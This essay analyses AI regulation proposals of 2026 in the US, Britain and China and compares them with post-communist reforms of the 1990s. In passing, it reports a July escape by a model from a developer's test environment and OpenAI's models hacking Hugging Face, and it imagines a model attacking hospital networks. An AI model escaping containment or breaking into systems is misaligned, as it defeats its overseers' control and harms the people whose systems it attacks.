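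Eight days before that order, Republican Jay Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, and Democrat Lori Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would also have given the federal AI centre $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

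In return, the draft would for three years have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the expiry date would force Congress to revisit the issue. The expiry date would also have given companies that valued a single national rule a reason to accept a stricter one.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition to the draft among industry, labour and civil society groups. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written, because courts might read its override of state laws broadly. He would have accepted a deal in which Congress replaced only the state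 laws on catastrophic risk.

The sponsors moved towards that exchange on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only the most advanced models. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports but leave states free to protect consumers and children. Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill.

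In September three senators, including the Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating a stronger bill but had not published its text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

| | House draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
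|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | The same, in tiers by size of developer | A duty of care against catastrophic risks |
| Strongest power | Fines and court orders | Emergency orders to suspend a model | Blocking a release, subject to appeal in court |
| State laws | Three-year override of laws on model development | Override limited to catastrophic-risk duties | Override, scope unpublished |

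### What the FRONTIER Act fixes and leaves open

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by size. A developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report when releasing it. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

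These verifiers would have a much stronger position than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's August report, because the developer must show them unredacted records and the government receives their findings at the same time as the developer. The developer could still redact what the public sees.

The bill also tries to avoid the EU's problem of duties taking effect before the institutions to support them exist. The duty to retain a verifier begins a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. But an official who disliked the scheme could block it by not licensing any verifiers, even though the bill sets a 180-day deadline for writing the licensing rules. European legislators dropped a similar condition from their postponement of the EU's duties.

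The bill requires officials to review the rules for safety plans every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. Officials may raise the thresholds, which would exempt more models, but only Congress could lower them. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it even though its abilities were the same.

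The override's timing is also a problem, because developers would not need a safety plan until at least a year after the bill became law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, praised the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise there could be a period when neither applied.

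The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. There was still no federal standard in early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

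Until 2026, the federal government mostly delayed making rules for AI. The 2026 bills contain a plan for learning through incident reports, licensed verifiers and review dates, but so far it is only a proposal. Evidence about AI models did much more to prompt this plan than evidence about how well the state laws worked. The evidence about models included Mythos and the July escape from a developer's test environment that one sponsor cited when introducing the bill.

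### Which companies want which rules

Hellman's argument predicts that some companies will support a first rule, defend it against repeal and then resist the next one. AI companies have certainly spent money on lobbying. A news article republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu describes OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as "pouring millions" into new lobbying operations. According to public filings, OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic spent $280,000 and $720,000.

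Much larger sums went into elections. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state-by-state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

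The companies therefore did not act as a bloc. Andreessen Horowitz has behaved most like Company B in the earlier example, which loses from the first rule and wants no rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws. That also looks like Company B's behavior, although if OpenAI wants one weak national rule in place of several stricter state ones, it would be like Company A.

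Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but this alone is weak evidence that the company wants further rules, because it already published a safety policy and the law made its competitors do something similar. Its $20 million is better evidence that it wants them, as Company C would. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would hold back smaller rivals. SB 53 would be a poor way to do that, since its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

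The side with more money did not always win. Large technology companies supported the 2025 moratorium, but opposition from state officials, child-safety campaigners and others defeated it, and it got only one vote in the Senate. Consumer and safety groups later got the override in the House bill narrowed. Both results fit Hellman's view that reform does better when the people hurt by it, or by the lack of it, have a say.

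But the main part of his prediction remains untested, because there is no federal rule yet for companies to defend against repeal. Supporters of strong state laws, who blocked preemption, are as responsible for the current stalemate in Congress as the companies that blocked federal duties. The United States has stalled, but it has not settled into a partial reform equilibrium. If Congress passes a transparency law and the largest developers then fight only its verification rules, Hellman's account will be much more convincing.

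### Britain: a plan without a date

Britain started with something close to a deliberate plan. In March 2023 the Conservative government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the financial regulator would deal with lending software and the medicines regulator with diagnostic tools. The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers promised to monitor the results centrally and expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles if the voluntary approach proved too weak.

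The approach allowed narrow laws where a problem was clear. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 established who is legally responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and in 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent. The government also founded what is now the AI Security Institute.

The British government repeatedly delayed the next step, a bill to regulate AI. Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim without announcing a bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had put the bill off, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

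Neither reason had much to do with learning about AI risks. AI companies and the creative industries were in a bitter dispute over copyright, and adding that issue to a narrow safety bill made the bill depend on a much harder agreement. Poland's reformers avoided this problem by setting up a securities regulator before settling how to privatize every large firm.

The present government has given another reason to wait. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On 30 November he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would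 use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

This order makes some sense because British rules can do little about a model that a company trains in California, and companies might release fewer models in a small market that demanded too much. An international agreement could also make it harder for a later British government to retreat. But the EU could offer membership to the countries whose reforms it anchored, and a statement of principles carries no comparable reward. One jurisdiction's law can also come first and spread, as California's did.

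Britain's institute therefore still produces the information that a gradual strategy needs, but no date or finding obliges ministers to act on it. Since 2024, Britain has been delaying regulation rather than deliberately phasing it in, whatever the merits of the original plan. The Manchester Compact would change that only if the government also set a date for the bill. Otherwise, any large country reluctant to sign the compact could delay binding duties on British companies.

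### China: rules that build on one another

China has moved through the steps faster than the United States or Britain. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has usually written rules for one kind of AI at a time, often with other ministries.

| Rule | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms, let users switch off personal recommendations |
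| "Deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes, verify users' identities |
| Generative AI, interim measures | August 2023 | Control training data and output, pass a security assessment |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden ones in a file's metadata |

China's regulator created a register of algorithms under its first rule and used it again for the next two. Officials therefore had some practice reading companies' filings before ChatGPT made text generators popular. Matt Sheehan described this method in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), and expected the separate rules to prepare the way for a general AI law.

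The regulator also relaxed its draft rules on generative AI after Chinese companies and scholars objected to them. The April 2023 draft would have required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. It would also have given developers three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final version in July required only effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month limit and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. The government also wanted a domestic AI industry, so evidence was not the only reason for the change.

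In February 2024, six months after the interim measures took effect, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements that companies could test their models against. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The EU, by contrast, agreed on its duties for high-risk AI almost three years before the first standard supporting them became usable.

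These tests are quick to write partly because many of the banned answers are political, and officials can decide for themselves what counts as acceptable. It is much harder to test whether a model would help a skilled attacker or evade human control. China's guidance on such dangers, a 2024 "governance framework" updated in 2025, is voluntary.

Although the measures are called interim, they have no expiry date and no scheduled review, like Hungary's interim constitution. By the end of 2025 the regulator had added standards and labelling rules to supplement them but had not replaced the text. In December 2025 it published a draft of another set of interim measures, for chatbots that imitate human personalities.

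China still had no general AI law at the end of 2025. Its cabinet, the State Council, planned in 2023 and again in 2024 to send a draft to the national legislature, but dropped the draft from its 2025 plan, which referred only to advancing legislation for AI's healthy development. In October 2025, the legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, effective from January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring.

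This could be good gradualism, if officials concluded that narrow rules were working and that a general law would lock in categories too soon. It could also mean that the government put industrial growth first or that ministries could not agree. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because the government does not publish the evidence behind its decisions.

China's method, though, is the clearest case of deliberate gradualism among the three countries. It collected information through a register, reused its tools and added rules as new products appeared. As with its dual-track prices, a strong state kept the old obligations in force while it tried new ones. The regulator could also revise a rule without a vote in parliament, which made mistakes easier to correct. But it can also make mistakes without an independent court or newspaper to expose them, and the people who use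 the chatbots have no say in what the tests measure.

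## Does the argument carry over from the 1990s to AI?

The AI rules of the last few years fit some of the patterns from the 1990s and contradict others. A partial fit could be luck, so the analogy is worth writing out as an argument and checking step by step.

1. Governments have to build oversight of AI before they know what will work.
2. Trying out early rules gives them information they can use.
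3. Early choices are hard to undo.
4. Those who gain from early choices can block later rules.
5. Officials who can enforce rules are scarce.

A government should therefore start with a few duties it can enforce, keep their details easy to change, and decide in advance how it will take the next step.

Each premise supports a different part of this conclusion. Starting small makes sense mainly if governments learn from early rules. The starting point matters much only if early choices are hard to undo, and a short list of duties is easier to enforce than a long one only if officials are scarce. All five premises held in most of the post-communist countries, but each faces a serious objection when applied to AI.

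### Uncertainty and learning

The reformers of 1990 did not know how to get from a planned economy to a market one, but they could study working market economies by visiting the Frankfurt stock exchange or reading Swedish company law. No country has a system of AI oversight that has worked for long enough to copy. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, add that governments do not agree on what kind of issue AI is. Some see it mainly as a way to industrialise and others as a source of cyberattacks or lost jobs, whereas in 2020 few governments doubted that COVID-19 was an infectious disease.

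This makes the uncertainty worse for AI than it was in the 1990s. One could object that AI is not so new, because governments already regulate other dangerous technologies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

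Governments can copy procedures such as licensing and independent accident investigation from these industries, but not their tests. An aircraft inspector can load a wing until it breaks and knows roughly what load the wing will meet in flight. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend.

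The letter also gives reason to doubt that learning by trial would work for AI. The institute saw no reliable proof that today's safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A Polish official who learned to spot a misleading prospectus in 1991 could still use that skill in 1998, but an official who learns to test this year's models may have to start again next year. Nagar and Eaves cite METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months. At that rate, models would go from one-day tasks to eleven-day tasks in the two years between reviews of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

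But officials also learn which companies report bad news promptly and which records show what happened, and that knowledge lasts longer. Guterres wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

A government learns about AI incidents only if somebody has to report them. In a September letter, weeks after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the British parliament's science and technology committee, Chi Onwurah, was still asking ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

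### Persistence, early winners and scarce officials

AI laws have so far been easy to change. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone had to obey it. But hardly anyone had built anything around those rules yet. And if a legislature does nothing about AI, older laws written for other purposes still apply and can shape AI in ways no one chose. Nagar and Eaves cite a study of how American social media platforms first handled deepfakes. The platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright had a specific law behind it.

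Nagar and Eaves expect AI to magnify small differences between countries' institutions. They compare AI to the Black Death, after which serfdom weakened in Western Europe but grew stronger in Eastern Europe, where lords held down wages. This is only one example, and they chose it knowing the outcome. The Polish and Czech stock markets are better evidence because the two countries were alike in many other ways.

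AI companies have less reason to block reform than the Russian oil managers had. Further reform ended the oil managers' rents, whereas an AI company could keep selling its product under a stricter law. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), some executives have asked for a slowdown, including people linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

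Still, calling for a general slowdown does not mean accepting an inspector. In September several leading executives signed an agreement with President Trump that focused mainly on self-regulation. Companies can also gain influence without opposing any particular rule. In her letter, Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping the public post.

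The premise is only that early winners can block later rules, not that they will. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which followed Governor Newsom's veto, used the history of oil and tobacco companies in a similarly limited way. It described how those companies had misrepresented important data, but did not suggest that AI companies had the same motives.

Rich countries today have much stronger states than Russia had in 1992, so enforcement capacity may also seem less scarce. In June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model without needing an AI law. But the order showed only that the government could force a company to act, not that it could judge well when to do so. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic did not think the security concern justified the order, and because there was no hearing, nobody had to decide who was right.

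Most countries have far less capacity than the United States. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### Fast rules or fast deployment?

In 1990, "going fast" mostly meant removing controls. For AI, it can mean writing rules quickly or letting companies release models quickly, and the lesson of the 1990s depends on which of these we compare to the post-communist reforms.

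| Finding from the 1990s | If reform corresponds to releasing AI | If reform corresponds to regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reformers mostly ended up with better institutions | Let companies release models quickly | Pass a comprehensive law quickly |
| China's step-by-step reforms worked | Release models in stages | Add rules in stages |
| Hungary's bankruptcy rule swamped its courts | Slow the releases until regulators can cope | Slow the rules until regulators can cope |
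| Early winners blocked later reforms | Expect companies that gained from early release to resist controls | Expect companies that gained from the first rule to resist the next |

The two readings lead to nearly opposite advice on speed, because companies keep releasing models while a legislature acts slowly. Both lead to the same conclusion about early winners and imply that a government should hire inspectors. But if the inspectors are not there yet, the government would delay model releases under one reading and the rules under the other.

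Both readings need qualification. A government that did nothing in 1990 kept its old controls, but few controls exist for AI, so a government that is cautious about making rules takes more risk with the technology.

The fast reformers also had an easier job in one respect, because a government can stop fixing the price of bread without inspectors but needs them to check AI models. Poland's success in removing controls almost overnight is weak evidence that a government can add them as quickly. Lipton and Sachs preferred simple measures because they doubted that officials could manage subtle ones. Someone with the same doubt today would favour a short AI law over a long one.

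The stock markets of Warsaw and Prague are a better guide, because in both cities we can separate how fast the government wrote rules from how fast the market grew. Poland wrote its rules quickly and let its market grow slowly, while the Czech Republic did the opposite. For AI, the Polish approach would mean regulating quickly and releasing models slowly. Most AI regulators can at best regulate quickly, since they have little control over the pace of releases. They can't learn from Poland how well early rules work when the market is growing fast.

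### Harms that a later rule cannot repair

Most of the economies that shrank in the 1990s eventually grew again, though people had died early in the meantime. Some AI harms might be impossible to recover from. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, for example, better rules adopted afterwards could not reverse the deaths. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

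Option value is usually a reason to wait before committing. But when a model could do permanent harm, option value can be a reason to restrict the model before anyone has proved it dangerous, because the government can lift the restriction later.

But delay can do permanent harm too, for instance to patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped find. At a UN summit in Barbados in November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. The case for early restriction is therefore strongest for the few abilities that could do irreparable damage, such as helping to design a pathogen, and much weaker for ordinary uses.

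### Is there an external anchor for AI?

The prospect of EU membership anchored reform because candidate countries badly wanted to join, had to meet detailed conditions and could fail. In November 2026, French, UN and British leaders each promoted an international agreement that might anchor AI oversight in a similar way.

President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call came first, on 9 November. Its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power, and the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories.

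Two weeks later, Macron argued that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. Companies would then risk losing that access. But signing a statement is easy, so access would have to depend on verified conduct.

Europe also has less bargaining power over AI companies than it had over countries that wanted to join the EU, because a government that badly wants a company's models can't easily threaten to exclude them. After the American order in June, Macron made what SecurityWeek called a "forceful plea" to the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself.

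Guterres made his proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November. News agencies reported that he wanted a global framework within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In the UN's own account, which allAfrica republished, he asked countries to "begin discussions" on one. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

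A binding agreement within a year looks unlikely. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and GDN Online reported that the organisers of the UN's July dialogue did not intend it to produce a treaty. The most promising idea from the summit may be the participants' proposal to give countries access to shared regional pools of computing power. If access depended on having a working regulator, poorer countries would have a reason to create one. But this would have little influence on the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

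Both of those countries belong to the G20, where Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact. That could give the compact wider reach than the Paris Call, but Britain would then have to persuade the American government. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that President Trump played down the risks of AI in September. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Burnham warned that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow.

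A smaller British promise may be more useful. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. Even if the compact fails, AI regulators could use common tests for guidance, as EU candidates used the European Commission's yearly reports, though the tests would not give a government a reason to keep its rules.

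None of the three proposals yet includes a reward that a government would lose by abandoning its rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested that buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. This would not need a treaty. Barbados could hardly insist on it alone, but a large group of countries using the same contract might be able to.

### Two governments and one surprise

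Suppose the governments of two countries know the same amount about AI. One country has an agency with 100 engineers and a two-page law. The law requires large developers to accept inspections, requires developers to report serious incidents, and lets the agency suspend a model for 30 days, or longer if a court agrees. The other country has a 200-page law with risk categories, required tests and fines, but has not set up an agency to apply it.

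A developer then releases a model that can break into hospital networks without human help. Neither legislature expected this.

| Time | Capable agency, thin law | Detailed law, no agency |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Engineers get access to the model and reproduce the attack on a test network | Ministers read the company's statement and ask lawyers which risk category applies |
| First month | The agency suspends the model and warns hospitals | The lawyers find that the model passed every required test, so the company has obeyed the law |
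| Second month | Before the 30 days run out, a court hears the engineers and the company, and decides whether to extend the suspension | A hospital sues, and the court looks for an expert who does not work for a developer |
| Sixth month | The agency publishes a test for the new ability and begins to inspect other developers | Parliament debates an amendment, and a ministry advertises for its first engineers |

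Having the agency does not make a country safe. If the developer had published the model's weights, a suspension would stop only the company's own service. Officials could also misjudge the danger or use their power against a company the government disliked, so a court has to review the suspension.

The other government could perhaps use a power meant for another purpose, as the United States did in June, and stop the model in the first week. But it would have nobody to advise it on whether to do so or when the model was safe to release again.

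The thought experiment favours the agency because nobody foresaw the jump in ability. If the detailed law had required a test for hacking, the developer's own lawyers would probably have insisted on it before release. Suppose a foreseen danger does harm of 10 in the country with the detailed law and no agency, and 20 in the country with the thin law and an agency, because companies there have less guidance. Suppose an unforeseen danger does harm of 100 in the first country and 30 in the second. The agency is then the better choice if more than one danger in eight is unforeseen. Most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress, so the true share could easily be higher.

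Britain is like the country with the agency, but without the two-page law. Its AI Security Institute can test models, but Onwurah still had to ask in her letter whether voluntary commitments from the companies were enough. An agency in this position might reproduce the attack in the first week if the developer gave it access, but after that it could only advise.

### What a historical analogy can establish

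Policymakers often start from systems they already know, which *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls a normal way for institutions to learn. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It found that many uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike, although critics often object that they are too different. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, and the failure of early plans for international control is a warning to people who propose something similar for AI. Sometimes the lesson comes from a difference between the technologies, such as that inspectors would have much more trouble tracking software than uranium.

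Hatz also reports other researchers' objection that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun. The post-communist transitions offer some thirty cases, although the countries shared many of the same advisers and reformed at about the same time. These extra cases help us work out what happened in the 1990s, but even a hundred more would not show whether AI resembles that period.

Numerical findings from the 1990s do not transfer to AI. Merlevede and Schoors' threshold for preferring slow reform, for instance, has no meaning for an AI law. Counterexamples are more useful. Many of Russia's new owners did not press for good courts, which refutes the claim that owners always will, so anyone who expects AI companies to demand strong oversight has to explain why they would behave differently. An explanation such as Hellman's can also transfer as a hypothesis about which rules AI companies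 will defend and which they will fight.

The argument also depends on getting the history right. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the story that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is too simple. Popular accounts of the 1990s oversimplify too. People who blame shock therapy for ruining Russia tend to forget that its opponents removed Gaidar within a year. Poland privatized its large firms slowly, which people tend to forget when they credit shock therapy with saving the country.

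It also helps to try other comparisons, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* encourages. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, considered nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found important differences between governing physical and nonphysical assets. The history of encryption software is probably a better guide to the release of model weights than Russian privatization is, because a factory is a physical asset that stays in place. But some of the studies of nuclear and aviation safety in Hatz's review also recommend deep technical expertise inside the regulator, so we can be more confident in this advice than in advice based on the 1990s alone.
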